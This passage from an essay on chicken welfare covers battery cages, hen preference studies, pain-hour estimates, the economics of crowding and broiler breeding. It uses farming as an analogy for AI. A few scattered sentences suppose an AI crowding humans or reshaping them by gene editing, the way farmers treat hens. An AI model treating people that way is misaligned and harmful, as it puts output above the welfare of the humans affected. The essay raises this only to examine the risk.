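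None of the people in this history seem to have wanted chickens to suffer. Steele wanted an income, and many people wanted cheap food. The founders of the 1935 plan wanted fewer chicks to die, which is the clearest case of an intention helping the birds, although farmers also stood to gain. According to an article in the agricultural economics magazine Choices, the discovery about antibiotics came as American farmers were struggling to keep up with demand, but McKenna's account of a glut and a search for lower costs fits 1948 better. Either way, chicken became cheap. Americans ate 8.6 pounds of broiler meat each in 1950 and 37.2 pounds in 1971, according to the National Register of Historic Places.

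Because people wanted cheap food, public money paid for much of the early research and for disease testing. But the aim was to benefit people, and it gave nobody a reason to stop cutting costs when further cuts harmed the birds. Jukes defended the result all his life. In 1971 he asked whether the country had so many animals that it could ignore the need to feed them by the most economical means. In 1992 he questioned whether animals feel better with more space, since people choose to crowd together at sports events. He had at least considered what crowding was like for the animals, but his comparison is poor because people at a sports event have chosen to be there and can leave.

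## The laying hen in a battery cage

Many scientific studies address Jukes's question of whether animals feel better with more space, and much of this research is about laying hens. Schuck-Paim, Negro-Calduch and Alonso reported in *Laying hen mortality in different indoor housing systems* (2021) that the world has about 7.5 billion laying hens, most of them in battery cages. In the United States, 62.9% of hens lived in cages in April 2024, mostly battery cages, according to HSI's *Welfare Issues with Furnished Cages for Egg-Laying Hens* (2024).

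A battery cage typically holds five to nine hens and gives each one 412 to 438 square centimeters, according to *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*. That is about 70% of a sheet of letter paper. The cage is around 40 centimeters high. Its wire floor slopes so that eggs roll out to a collection belt, and droppings fall through the mesh. It has no nest, perch or litter, and a hen can't spread her wings in it.

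### From hatchery to slaughter

Half of all chicks are male, and hatcheries kill most of these by gassing or grinding them soon after they hatch. Austria, France, Germany and Luxembourg have banned this. Hatcheries there check the sex of the embryos and discard the male eggs, or farmers raise the males for meat. Raising these males earns so little that farmers often neglect them, and death rates can reach 30%, according to *Welfare of laying hens on farm*, an opinion for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) by Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2023).

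Workers vaccinate the female chicks and, in many countries, trim their beaks. The chicks go to a rearing farm at one to three days old and grow up without a mother. Hens that will live in cages often grow up in wire cages too, with nothing to scratch or perch on. They move to the laying house at about 17 weeks and lay until they are 70 to 100 weeks old, when the farmer sends them to slaughter.

American farmers put 60 to 80% of caged hens through an induced molt, on average at 65 to 70 weeks of age. They withhold feed or cut its nutrients until the hens stop laying and shed their feathers. Afterwards, the hens lay at a higher rate again. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that hens suffer prolonged hunger and stress when farmers remove feed or substantially reduce its nutrients.

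In 2021 the European Union's 376 million hens produced 6.4 million tonnes of eggs, or 17 kilograms per hen. At 60 grams an egg, that is about 280 eggs a year, compared with perhaps a dozen for the hen's wild ancestor, the red junglefowl.

Farmers trim beaks because hens peck one another, sometimes to death. In the usual European method, a machine holds the day-old chick by the head and directs infrared radiation at the tip of the beak, which wears away or falls off within two weeks. An older method cuts the beak with a blade heated above 650°C. It causes lasting pain and can leave neuromas (abnormal growths of nerve cells). Researchers have not found neuromas after infrared trimming, so long-term pain seems less likely.

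Beak trimming does protect other hens. In one Australian comparison of free-range flocks, 73% of hens in flocks with intact beaks had feather damage or wounds, compared with 5% in trimmed flocks. But Nielsen and colleagues say good management should make trimming unnecessary, since pecking results partly from how farmers house the birds. Trimming changes the hen to suit the housing, which is a literal example of step 2 of the argument.

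### How scientists find out what a hen wants

In 1964 the British campaigner Ruth Harrison published *Animal Machines*, which described battery cages, broiler sheds and veal crates to a public that knew little about them. The outcry led the British government to appoint a committee under the zoologist Rogers Brambell. In its 1965 report, the committee said that a farm animal should at least be able to stand up, lie down, turn around, groom itself and stretch its limbs. It also said that welfare includes an animal's feelings, which scientists could learn about from the animal's body and behavior. Modern animal welfare science largely began with this report.

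The committee had advised against floors of thin hexagonal wire, which looked uncomfortable, but when the researchers Barry Hughes and A. J. Black let hens choose between floors in 1973, the hens preferred the hexagonal wire. Choice tests like this replace a human guess with the animal's own preference, but that preference can depend on what the animal knows. In the 1970s the biologist Marian Dawkins found that hens accustomed to battery cages at first chose a cage over an outdoor run, then switched to the run after a little experience of it.

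A choice also shows only which option the hen prefers, and the preference may be slight. Researchers can look for signs that the decision was close. In *Behavioural and Physiological Effects of Finely Balanced Decision-Making in Chickens*, 15 hens chose between doors leading to pens. When the options were nearly equal, the hens switched between doors more often, took longer to reach a pen and had faster heartbeats once inside.

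Making a hen work for something better measures how much she wants it. Cooper and Appleby (2003), in *The Value of Environmental Resources to Domestic Hens*, trained 12 hens to push a locked door that opened after a set amount of work. In some trials the door led to a nest box, and the hen faced it 80, 60, 40 or 20 minutes before she was due to lay. In others it led to her home pen, which had food, and she faced it after one to four hours without food. Forty minutes before laying, hens worked about as hard for the nest as they did for the home pen after four hours without food. Twenty minutes before laying, they worked harder for the nest than they did in any other test.

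This shows that a nest matters to a hen about as much as food does after four hours without it, and a battery cage withholds the nest before every egg. It doesn't show that a hen without a nest feels desperate, because four hours without food is not starvation. Mancinelli (2025) used a similar test with weighted doors and found that hens pushed up to 750 grams to get outdoors, while none pushed 650 grams for feed. The maximum weight each hen would push averaged 445 grams and didn't differ between outdoor access and feed.

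Injury and disease are easier to observe, though not always easy to measure. The most studied injury is a fracture of the keel, the bone that runs along a hen's breast. Nielsen and colleagues describe a comparison of hens in furnished cages. Those with fractures perched, ate, walked and jumped less than those without, and they also weighed less and laid fewer eggs. Inspectors usually check for fractures by feeling the bone, but in one test experienced assessors found only 37% of the fractures at its tail end, where most fractures occur in some flocks.

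To learn how hens behave when frustrated, Ian Duncan and David Wood-Gush taught hungry hens to eat from a dish and then covered the food with clear plastic. The hens paced back and forth. Hens in battery cages pace in a similar way before they lay, which suggests that they are frustrated at having no nest. We can't tell from pacing how bad the frustration feels, but together with the effort hens make to reach a nest, it is good evidence that the lack of one bothers them.

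### Battery cages, furnished cages and aviaries

Furnished cages, also called enriched cages, are larger and have some equipment. An aviary is a building where hens can move around freely indoors, often on several tiers. The figures below for furnished cages and aviaries follow European rules and practice.

| | Battery cage | Furnished cage | Aviary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space per hen | 412–438 cm² | 750 cm² | about 1,100 cm² |
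| Hens in a group | 5–9 | usually 40–80 | hundreds or thousands |
| Nest | none | one or two per cage | rows of nest boxes |
| Litter | none | small scratching area | at least a third of the usable area |

The European Union has banned battery cages, so EFSA compared aviaries with furnished cages instead. Nielsen and colleagues found that hens in furnished cages can't move, forage, dustbathe or stretch enough, and that this affects every hen for her whole life. They rated these problems as slight in cage-free houses. A battery cage has less space and no furnishings, so it must be at least as bad in these respects.

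They also estimated how much space hens need. Their model treats each hen as a disc, adds the distance she likes to keep from her neighbors, and averages over what the flock is doing:

space per hen = Σ *p*ᵢ × π(*r*ᵢ + *R*ᵢ)² ÷ 0.9069

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of hens engaged in activity *i*, *r*ᵢ is the radius of the disc a hen covers while doing it, and *R*ᵢ is half the distance between neighbors. The 0.9069 allows for the gaps between circles. They used the model and expert judgment to recommend at most four hens per square meter, or at least 2,500 square centimeters per hen. That is about six times what a battery cage provides and more than twice what European rules require in an aviary.

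Furnished cages provide nests, but low-ranking hens sometimes use them to hide from other hens. Cage-free houses have more nests and more room to get away.

Broken bones are the main welfare argument against aviaries. Hens in aviaries fall and crash into perches, and older studies found the fewest keel fractures in cages, even though caged hens have weaker bones. A Danish study from 2021 found no significant difference in the share of hens with fractures between furnished cages and cage-free houses, although the affected cage-free hens had more fractures each. Fractures in caged hens are harder to detect by touch, so earlier studies may have missed many. Breeders have selected small hens that lay many large eggs, and some researchers now suspect that laying itself causes many fractures, which better housing alone would not prevent.

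The evidence on pecking is mixed. One study that Nielsen and colleagues cite found injurious pecking rates of 33% in furnished cages and 24% in free-range housing, but cannibalism rates of 2.5% in furnished cages and 8.8% in free-range housing. Several other studies found no significant difference. Cage-free hens also sometimes pile on top of one another and smother those underneath.

Furnished cages and cage-free systems each have advantages, so which is better overall depends on how one weighs them. *Welfare assessment of laying hens in furnished cages and non-cage systems* found that cage-free hens were more active and less fearful, while hens in furnished cages had fewer deaths and fractures. When the researchers combined all their measures into one score, the systems didn't differ significantly. EFSA's experts still recommended ending the use of cages. This disagreement is about furnished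 cages, and the case against battery cages is stronger.

### Counting hours of pain

The Welfare Footprint method tries to make the weighing explicit. Alonso and Schuck-Paim, in *Cumulative Pain*, propose measuring welfare loss as time spent in pain, where pain includes distress such as frustration or fear. Researchers list the harms in a housing system and estimate how many animals suffer each one and for how long at each of four intensities. Annoying pain is easy to ignore most of the time. Hurtful pain disrupts what the animal is doing, disabling pain prevents most normal activity and enjoyment, and excruciating pain is unbearable. For each intensity,

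average hours per animal = sum over all harms of (share of animals affected × hours each affected animal spends at that intensity).

If 40% of hens broke a bone and each injured hen spent 100 hours in disabling pain, the average across all hens would be 40 hours.

*Welfare Footprint Project*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the hours of pain that a hen avoids by living in an aviary instead of a battery cage. *Improving hen welfare* gives the same differences as percentages, from which the approximate totals follow:

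| Intensity | Battery cage | Aviary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annoying | 6,730 hours | 2,090 hours | 4,645 hours |
| Hurtful | 4,060 hours | 1,750 hours | 2,313 hours |
| Disabling | 430 hours | 155 hours | 275 hours |
| Excruciating | 3 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 36 seconds |

The difference in excruciating pain is too small to be statistically significant. Most of the difference in disabling pain comes from the lack of a nest. An hour of frustration before each egg would add up to about 280 hours a year, so the size of that difference depends heavily on whether that hour is really disabling. Cooper and Appleby's hens worked hard for a nest, but we can't infer from their effort which of the four categories their frustration belongs in.

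A caged hen's hours of pain add up to about 11,200. If the lights are on for 16 hours a day, even a hen that lays until she is 100 weeks old is awake for only about 9,300 hours after she starts laying. Some of the hours of pain must therefore overlap or fall outside that time, so subtracting the total from her waking hours does not show how much of her waking life was good.

Rethink Priorities tested the method by having three animal welfare scientists redo four of the estimates for farmed chickens. The new estimates overlapped little with the originals, which suggests that the original ranges were too narrow, but the originals were consistently too low. The exact hours are therefore unreliable. The conclusion that battery cages are worse than aviaries is more reliable, because it also fits the evidence on nests and movement.

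### The producers' case for cages

Producers argue that cages keep hens cleaner and healthier, so that fewer die. They have a point about hygiene, because caged hens stand above their droppings and have no litter to stir into dust. One study cited by EFSA measured up to 31.6 milligrams of dust per cubic meter in aviaries and 2.3 in cages, and found more severe lung damage in the aviary hens. Fossum, Jansson and colleagues report in *Causes of mortality in laying hens in different housing systems* (2009) that farms sent more dead hens for examination when Sweden changed its housing systems between 2001 and 2004.

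Some of the health problems in cage-free housing lessen with practice. Fifteen years after Switzerland banned battery cages, Swiss flocks were mostly free of infectious diseases that were common elsewhere, thanks to vaccination and better hygiene. Dust is harder to get rid of, because hens need litter to scratch and bathe in.

Weeks, Lambton and Williams (2016), in *Implications for Welfare, Productivity and Sustainability*, analyzed 3,851 flocks and found more deaths in loose housing than in cages. An average of 10% of hens in free-range flocks had died by 60 to 80 weeks, but the figure for individual flocks ranged from zero to 69%. This wide range suggests that management greatly affects how many hens die.

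Schuck-Paim and colleagues then looked at whether farmers get better at running aviaries, using data on 6,040 flocks and 176 million hens in 16 countries. Since 2000, the share of aviary hens that died by 60 weeks had fallen by 0.35 to 0.65 percentage points a year, while deaths in battery cages had stayed level. In the most recent data, average deaths were 3 to 5%, with no significant difference between systems. The study had no data from China or India, two of the largest egg producers, and two of the three researchers also devised the Welfare Footprint method. Workers may also miss some dead birds in aviaries. In Norway, where nobody trims beaks, 3.44% of aviary hens died in 2019 against 1.96% in enriched cages, according to *Flock Factors Correlated with Elevated Mortality in Non-Beak Trimmed Aviary-Housed Layers*. Mortality may therefore still be slightly lower in cages in some countries.

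Even a clearly lower death rate in cages would be weak evidence of how the surviving hens feel. As Schuck-Paim and colleagues put it, "what makes animals suffer is not necessarily what kills them". A farmer loses eggs when a hen dies, but not when a hen paces for an hour before laying. Cages may even lower the death rate by keeping sick hens alive longer, because a hen too weak to walk can still reach food and water.

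## Why crowding pays even when each animal does worse

Farmers often say that profitable animals are happy animals, and some animal scientists agree. According to Lusk and Norwood (2011), in *Animal Welfare Economics*, Stanley Curtis argued in 2007 that the best measure of a farm animal's well-being is how well it produces and reproduces. If this were right, the most productive life would also be the best one, and step 4 of the argument would fail.

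Treating animals better can make farms more profitable. *Economics and Animal Welfare* (World Animal Protection, 2014) points out that healthy animals need fewer drugs and vet visits, gently handled animals grow faster, and animals that aren't hit on the way to slaughter have no bruised meat to throw away. In an example from Tilbrook (2015), sows with 3 square meters of floor each scored 75% on productivity, compared with 60% for sows with 1.4. Tilbrook also estimates that feather pecking adds 7 to 12% to the cost of producing eggs.

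A farmer wants the most profit from the whole farm rather than the most from each animal. If pecking loses the farmer money, the farmer only needs it to stop, and trimming beaks does that more cheaply than giving hens more to do.

### McInerney's curve

John McInerney, an agricultural economist at the University of Exeter, drew a graph of the conflict between animals and their owners. It is often called the welfare–productivity curve, and it plots an animal's welfare against the output that people get from it. McInerney (2002), in *Animal welfare ethics economics and productivity*, goes through it point by point:

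- At A, the animal lives as it would in the wild. It has some level of welfare, and nobody is trying to raise its output.
- Between A and B, people feed and shelter the animal, treat its diseases and keep predators away. Welfare and output rise together, and welfare peaks at B.
- Between B and C, people get more output by controlling the animal's life more closely and pushing its body harder. Each gain in output now costs some welfare.
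- At C, the stress is so great that the animal can't survive, and production collapses with it.

The claim about happy animals is true between A and B but fails past B, where output keeps rising while welfare falls. McInerney adds a point D, a little short of C, beyond which the law treats the farming as cruelty. He argues that if nobody valued welfare, it would be rational to farm "as close to point C as is prudent". An optimizer indifferent to welfare would do the same, keeping only enough distance from collapse to protect its output.

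McInerney guesses that most people would put indoor broiler farms close to the limit, with the most intensive dairy and pig farms not far above them. Grass-fed beef and outdoor pigs would come higher, and free-range poultry and sheep on open land higher still. McInerney's later article, *In what sense does animal welfare have an economic value?* (2016), also puts caged hens and intensive beef feedlots toward the bad end.

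The evidence for these positions is thin. McInerney points to broilers with ascites, a build-up of fluid in the belly, and to high-yielding dairy cows with udder infections, lameness and infertility. Such problems suggest that the animals' bodies are under strain, but nobody has measured the curve, and McInerney calls it a conceptual framework. Its vertical axis is *perceived* welfare, meaning what people believe about the animals. Those beliefs can be wrong, as the Brambell committee's belief about hexagonal wire was.

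Crowding doesn't fit easily on this graph. A crowded hen has a worse life and lays fewer eggs, but farmers crowd hens anyway because adding hens increases the total number of eggs per cage.

### A cage with invented numbers

Suppose that eggs sell for $0.10 each and that a hen costs $20 a year to keep. With three hens in a cage, each lays 310 eggs a year. Each added hen makes every hen in the cage lay 10 fewer. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

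With *n* hens in the cage, each lays 340 − 10*n* eggs, which sell for 34 − *n* dollars. After the $20 for her keep, each hen earns the farmer 14 − *n* dollars, so

profit per cage = *n*(14 − *n*).

| Hens in the cage | Eggs per hen | Eggs per cage | Profit per hen | Profit per cage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 310 | 930 | $11 | $33 |
| 5 | 290 | 1,450 | $9 | $45 |
| 7 | 270 | 1,890 | $7 | $49 |
| 8 | 260 | 2,080 | $6 | $48 |

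Each hen lays most when three share the cage, but the farmer earns most with seven. The seventh hen earns $7 and costs the farmer $1 in lost eggs from each of the other six, for a net gain of $1. An eighth would earn $6 and cost $7, so the farmer stops at seven without considering how the hens feel.

Crowding also means that more hens are needed to produce the same number of eggs. A million eggs take about 3,200 hens at three to a cage and 3,700 at seven. The more profitable arrangement therefore involves more hens, each with a worse life.

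The most profitable number of hens depends on prices. If eggs rose to 12 cents, it would be nine. Farmers behave roughly this way. O'Keefe, in the poultry trade article *Relationship between hen welfare and egg production*, writes that chicken and turkey producers put more birds in a house when margins are strong and fewer when margins are weak.

Lusk and Norwood work through a similar example for a whole barn. They assume that a hen is happiest with 170 square inches of space and lays the most eggs, 350 a year, with 150. Happiness and egg production vary with space in almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.99. Yet profit is highest with 1.97 million hens in the barn, each laying only 108 eggs a year, rather than with the 333,000 hens that would each lay 350. The larger flock produces 212.8 million eggs a year, compared with 116.5 million for the smaller one.

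Their numbers are also invented, and the resulting space per hen is unrealistically small, at about 25 square inches compared with 64 to 68 in a real battery cage. This is mainly because they assume a hen costs $1 a year to keep. At $20, their equations give about 113 square inches, which is still less than the hen would like but much better. Crowding is most profitable when animals are cheap and space is expensive. An AI that could breed humans easily but was short of space or energy would have the same reason to crowd them.

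### What happened when researchers crowded real hens

*Effect of High and Low Stocking Density on Age of Maturity* (Akbari Moghaddam Kakhki, Bakhshalinejad and colleagues, 2018) combined data on almost 40,000 caged hens from four flocks in North Carolina. Hens with 413 square centimeters each laid more eggs, ate more feed and were less likely to die in their first laying period than hens with 310. The feed needed to produce a given weight of eggs didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

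They also describe a 1982 trial in which D. L. Cunningham cut the space per hen from 484 square centimeters to 323. Each hen laid about 4% fewer eggs and ate about 12% less. With that spacing, a farmer could fit 50% more hens in the same space and get about 44% more eggs for only 32% more feed. Crowding reduces laying more among the invented hens, who each lay 7% fewer eggs when a cage holds seven instead of five.

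Cunningham and Gvaryahu (1987), in *Effects on productivity and aggressive behavior of laying hens*, compared groups of five and seven hens in cages of the same size. Hens in groups of seven each laid fewer eggs, weighed less and had poorer feathers, but they were no more likely to die, so a farmer who looked only at the death rate would have missed the harm.

Egg counts can also miss a decline in the hens' condition. In a trial of furnished cages reported in Canadian Poultry Magazine, space had little effect on how many eggs hens laid, but the most crowded hens had the worst feathers. Studies also disagree about how much crowding it takes to reduce laying. Widowski and colleagues conclude from the literature that laying generally falls once a caged hen has less than about 465 square centimeters. The typical battery cage gives her less than that, so producers who fill such cages are giving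 up eggs per hen to get more eggs per cage. This finding about laying is better evidence than McInerney's of where one kind of farm operates, because it comes from counting eggs.

In an article about their book *Compassion, by the Pound*, Norwood and Lusk (2011) write that some American farms gave each hen only 48 square inches (310 square centimeters). The book's explanation is the one in the cage example. In a blog post titled *Compassion by the Pound*, Lusk sums it up by saying that a larger group of slightly sadder animals can produce more than a smaller group of slightly happier ones.

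Norwood and Lusk think cage-free eggs are better for hens, but they point out that farms with cages need fewer hens for every 100 eggs. Someone who believes that hens suffer in both systems might therefore prefer a few suffering a lot to many suffering a little less. The logic is sound, but cages probably still cause more suffering in total. On the Welfare Footprint estimates, a caged hen spends almost three times as many hours in pain as a hen in an aviary, so an aviary would need almost three times as many hens per egg to cause more hours of pain. Those estimates are rough, but they could be quite wrong without changing the conclusion.

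### Why farmers who care crowd their animals too

So far the farmer in the example has cared only about money, but Lusk and Norwood accept that many real farmers care passionately about their animals. Competition makes it hard for these farmers to act on that concern.

Suppose each cage also costs $49 a year in repairs, interest and its share of the building. At ten cents an egg, a farmer with seven hens in each cage breaks even. A farmer who, out of sympathy, keeps only five loses $4 per cage, and one who keeps three loses $16. If the price of eggs rose, the kinder farmers could stay in business for a while. But then other people could profit by building barns with crowded cages, and their eggs would bring the price down again. The farmers who remain may care about their hens, but they have to crowd them to stay in business.

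This pressure makes farming a better precedent for competing AIs than for a single superintelligence. A superintelligence without rivals could give up some output for the sake of humans, if it cared about them at all.

If every farm were limited to five hens per cage, none could undercut the others. The price would settle at about 10.3 cents, and farms would break even again. Coefficient Giving, which funds work on farm animal welfare, calls this a collective action problem and credits the economist Yew-Kwang Ng with the point that profits need not fall when all producers raise standards together. American egg producers have done something similar through their trade group, United Egg Producers, whose guidelines raised the industry standard from 348 square centimeters per hen to between 432 and 555, according to Akbari Moghaddam Kakhki and colleagues.

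Such agreements are fragile when some competitors stay outside them. Coefficient Giving reports that eight large British fast-food chains, including KFC and Burger King, dropped their pledges to buy chicken raised to higher standards. They blamed supply shortages among other things, but Coefficient Giving thinks they would have overcome these obstacles if the change had been profitable. National laws have the same weakness if they don't cover imports, since shops can buy cheaper food from abroad.

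Farmers who have to give up cages are still under pressure to save space. Coefficient Giving's *How will hen welfare be impacted by the transition to cage-free* predicted that most American producers would choose aviaries, because stacked tiers let aviaries hold the most hens per building and make them the cheapest cage-free system.

### What better conditions cost, and who pays

In the invented example, an egg costs 10 cents to produce with seven hens per cage, 10.3 cents with five and 11.7 cents with three. Going from seven hens to five gives each hen 40% more space and adds only 3% to the cost, while going from seven to three adds 17%. McInerney expects the same pattern on real farms. The last gains in output harm animals most, so giving up a little output should improve their lives a good deal.

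Shop prices would rise even less, because farm costs make up only about a quarter of the price of food on average, by McInerney's estimate. If better conditions raised farm costs by 10%, as he assumes, the shop price would rise by 2.5%, or 20 cents on an $8 kilogram of chicken. Some changes cost more, however, and for eggs the farm's share can be as much as half.

Actual shop prices have differed by far more than this. Bovay and Sumner (2013) cite a 2010 study of American supermarkets, which found that cage-free white eggs cost $1 a dozen more than ordinary ones, a 56% premium. If the farm's share of the price was half or less, farm costs would have had to more than double to explain that difference. Much of the premium was probably the cost of selling a niche product, or a higher markup.

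Few people paid extra for cage-free eggs. Marginal Revolution's *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011) cited Norwood and Lusk's book as showing that 55% of Americans thought it inhumane to keep chickens in cages, yet cage-free eggs had never had more than 2% of the market. In California, 63% of voters backed a ban on cages in 2008, according to Canadian Poultry Magazine.

Economists disagree about how to interpret this. McInerney thinks that people who won't pay for something they say they want don't value it very much. Norwood and Lusk note that people choose the kinder product when they know someone is watching, but tend to buy the cheapest when nobody is. Being watched may explain some survey answers, but it can't explain the vote, because ballots are secret.

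Lusk and Norwood's other explanation is that animal welfare is a public good, because everyone who cares about sows can be pleased when a sow has a better life, whoever buys the pork. A shopper who buys cage-free eggs pays the whole extra dollar and changes the lives of very few hens, while a law makes everyone pay and changes millions of lives. Someone can therefore consistently vote for the law and buy the cheap eggs. This explanation fits the Californian result best, although voters may also have underestimated what the ban would cost them.

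More recent British research gives more reason for optimism about shoppers. Richard Bennett of the University of Reading says that people will pay more if the link between price and animal welfare is clear, according to Foodservice Footprint's *Willing to pay for higher welfare*. His team developed a welfare scale from 0 to 100 for the British government, described in Bennett, Balcombe and Maggs (2025), *Provision of a method for the economic valuation of animal welfare benefits*. The scores could also go on food labels. Eight in ten shoppers say they want them, but this may not predict what they will buy, since shoppers also said they disliked cages.

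Cage-free farming has grown far beyond its 2% share in 2011. *Not inevitable, not impossible* puts the cage-free share of hens at 47% in the United States and 62% in the European Union. Laws and large companies' promises probably account for most of this growth, since they bind many buyers at once.

### Technology that raises welfare and profit together

If producers sacrifice welfare whenever it costs money, one solution is to make it cheaper. McInerney says the task for science is to move the whole curve outward, so that an animal can have a better life at the same output. Yaman (2024), in *How to Be a Techno-Optimist for Animals*, gives this as the purpose of the think tank Innovate Animal Ag. Yaman compares this approach to the fight against climate change, where cheap solar panels did more than campaigns to tax carbon.

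The most advanced example is in-ovo sexing, which identifies male chicks in the egg so hatcheries don't have to hatch and kill them. Campaigns against killing chicks had achieved little while producers had no practical alternative. Then governments and charities, including Coefficient Giving, paid for work to bring down the cost. Hatcheries now use the technology for 28% of the European Union's hens, and it has arrived in the United States. Coefficient Giving estimates that the technology has spared more than 175 million chicks.

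Charities and companies are also promoting a vaccine that can replace the surgical castration of piglets, and sorted semen that can prevent the birth of unwanted male dairy calves. Yaman mentions hatching chicks on the farm where they will live, cameras that monitor welfare, and devices that stun fish before slaughter.

Some animal advocates object that such technology will entrench the industry. Tucker-Davis argues that even the best precision livestock farming, which uses sensors and software to monitor animals, makes intensive farms easier to expand and harder to replace. A reader of Coefficient Giving's newsletter adds that cheaper production could increase demand, and that people might feel better about eating meat.

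The effect on demand matters less when the improvement is larger. If a technology halved the suffering of each animal and lower prices led farmers to raise 5% more animals, total suffering would still fall by almost half. If it reduced each animal's suffering by only 3%, the extra animals would outweigh the benefit. The longer-term effect is harder to judge, because a technology that kept factory farms in business for an extra twenty years could do more harm than it prevented in the meantime.

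It also matters whether farmers can turn the improvement into more output. Vitamin D and vaccines moved the curve outward too, and farmers used much of the gain to keep more birds in less space. Software that detects disease early could have the same result, since it would make crowding less risky. In-ovo sexing is safer because it removes one harm completely without helping farmers fit more hens into a barn.

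Another reader of the newsletter suggests editing the animals' genes so that they react less to stress. Fear and panic use up energy that could go into growth, and stress before slaughter can spoil the meat, so farmers might pay for calmer animals. The reader admits that the profits are speculative. If the edit really made animals less afraid, they would benefit from farmers' self-interest. But a farmer would save just as much feed if the animal still felt afraid and only its body had stopped reacting.

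## The meat chicken bred for fast growth

Since the 1940s, breeders have been changing chickens to suit farms, without any gene editing, by breeding each generation from the birds that grow fastest. Meat chickens now grow so fast that many walk badly by six weeks of age, and a better shed only partly makes up for this.

In the 1940s, American broilers still came from the same breeds as laying hens and had little meat. As McKenna recounts in *Unbuilding the Chicken of Tomorrow*, the supermarket chain A&P thought a meatier bird would sell, and persuaded the Department of Agriculture to sponsor a national breeding contest, the Chicken of Tomorrow, with a $5,000 prize. About 1,500 people entered, and 40 reached the final in 1948. Each finalist sent fertile eggs to Georgetown, Delaware, where the organizers raised all the chicks under the same conditions for about twelve weeks. Charles Vantress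 of California won because his birds, a cross between Cornish and New Hampshire chickens, gained weight fastest. The runner-up, Henry Saglio, had the best carcasses.

Companies then crossed the winning lines to make the first commercial hybrids, according to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*. Two hybrids, the Cobb 500 and the Ross 308, now dominate the world's chicken farms. McKenna traces the first to Vantress's birds and the second to Saglio's. The offspring of hybrids vary too much to be useful to farmers, who therefore buy new hybrids for every flock. As a result, a few breeding companies decide what sort of body billions of chickens will have.

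### How selection changes traits that nobody chose

The basic formula of animal breeding is

gain per generation = heritability × (average of the chosen parents − average of the whole flock).

Heritability is the share of the differences between animals that they pass on to their young. Suppose a flock averages 2,000 grams at slaughter age, the chosen parents average 2,300, and heritability is 0.4. The next generation will average 0.4 × 300 = 120 grams more than the original flock.

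Genes that make a chicken heavier can also affect its appetite, bones or fertility, so these traits change too:

change in the other trait = *b* × gain in weight,

where *b* is how much the other trait changes, on average, with each inherited gram. If every 100 grams added 0.05 points on a lameness scale, one generation of selection would add 0.06 points, which nobody would notice. Twenty generations would add 1.2. (These numbers are invented.) A breeder can prevent this by also rejecting lame birds, but then has fewer heavy birds left to choose from, so growth improves more slowly.

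The University of Alberta keeps two strains of meat chicken, one that nobody has selectively bred since 1957 and the other since 1978. To measure how much selective breeding had changed meat chickens, Martin Zuidhof and his team at the university raised 180 chicks from each strain alongside 180 Ross 308 chicks from 2005, all on the same modern feed. They published the study in 2014.

| Strain | Weight at 56 days | Feed per kg of weight gained (to 42 days) | Feed per kg of breast meat (days 22–56) |
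|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 0.9 kg | 2.9 kg | 28 kg |
| 1978 | 1.8 kg | 1.9 kg | 17 kg |
| 2005 | 4.2 kg | 1.7 kg | 9 kg |

Since the birds ate the same feed in the same building, most of the difference must be genetic. The comparison slightly favors the newest strain, because the feed followed recommendations for the Ross 308 and the 1957 birds spilled some of theirs, but spilled feed can't explain a more than fourfold difference in weight.

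This was possible because chickens can be bred about once a year, which gave breeders nearly fifty generations between 1957 and 2005. Fifty human generations would take more than a thousand years, so an AI trying to reshape humans this much would probably edit their genes instead of breeding them selectively.

### Lameness, and whether it hurts

Knowles, Kestin and colleagues (2008), in *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, surveyed 176 flocks from five companies that together produced more than half of Britain's chicken. Trained vets visited each flock about three days before slaughter, watched at least 250 birds walk (about 51,000 across all flocks), and scored each bird from 0 (walks normally) to 5 (cannot stand). At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% of the birds scored 3 or worse, and 3.3% could barely walk or couldn't stand. The true figures were probably higher, since two large companies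 declined to take part and farms had already culled some of the lamest birds.

Knowles and colleagues also asked the farmers about their methods and estimated how each one related to a flock's average score:

| Difference between flocks | Change in average score (higher means lamer) |
|---|---|
| Birds one week older | +0.34 |
| 10 kg more chicken per square meter | +0.13 |
| One more hour of darkness a day | −0.08 |
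| Dusty or broken feed pellets | −0.15 |
| Whole wheat as 10% of the feed | −0.17 |
| All birds from one breeding company instead of the other | −0.24 |

Poor pellets probably help chickens because birds eat less when the pellets are broken, and so grow more slowly. Darkness and whole wheat probably work the same way. A survey can't prove this, because farms that differ in one method may differ in others, but slower growth is a simple explanation for several of these results. It also explains why farmers don't make the changes, since most would reduce production, as Knowles and colleagues point out.

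At one of the five companies, 8.5% of birds scored 3 or worse for lameness on the vets' first visits, compared with 23 to 30% at the other four. So farmers could have prevented much of the lameness without waiting for a new breed.

A chicken might limp because of its shape, without being in pain. *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens* (Danbury et al., 2000) tested whether lame birds were in pain by letting them choose between feed with and without a painkiller. The researchers first taught lame and sound broilers from commercial flocks to tell the two feeds apart by color. When the birds could eat from both, the lame ones ate significantly more of the drugged feed than the sound ones, and the lamer they were, the larger its share of their diet.

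If the drugged feed had tasted better, sound birds should have liked it as much as lame birds did. The drug also reduces inflammation, so it may have loosened stiff joints as well as dulling pain, but the birds would still have had to notice some benefit to prefer that feed. McGeown and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens*, timed birds on an obstacle course. Sound birds took about 11 seconds with or without the drug, while lame birds took 34 seconds without it and 18 with it. Together the two experiments are strong evidence that lameness hurts, at least at the levels of severity tested.

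McKenna cites a 1990s estimate by the animal scientist John Webster that about a quarter of heavy broilers are in chronic pain for about a third of their lives, or two weeks out of six. The proportion of birds fits the British survey well, but the duration is harder to check because the vets saw most flocks only once.

### Hearts, muscles and hungry parents

A larger muscle needs more oxygen. According to *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude*, broilers' muscles have outgrown their hearts and lungs, which makes them prone to ascites, the build-up of fluid in the belly that McInerney took as a sign of strain. The heart pumps harder to push blood through the lungs and eventually fails. Zuidhof's measurements suggest that selection didn't make the heart smaller than expected for a bird of that size. In all three strains, heart weight rose with roughly the three-quarter power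 of body weight, so a bird four times as heavy had a heart only about 2.8 times as heavy. Still, *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, a 2026 review, warns against concluding that fast growth inevitably causes heart failure.

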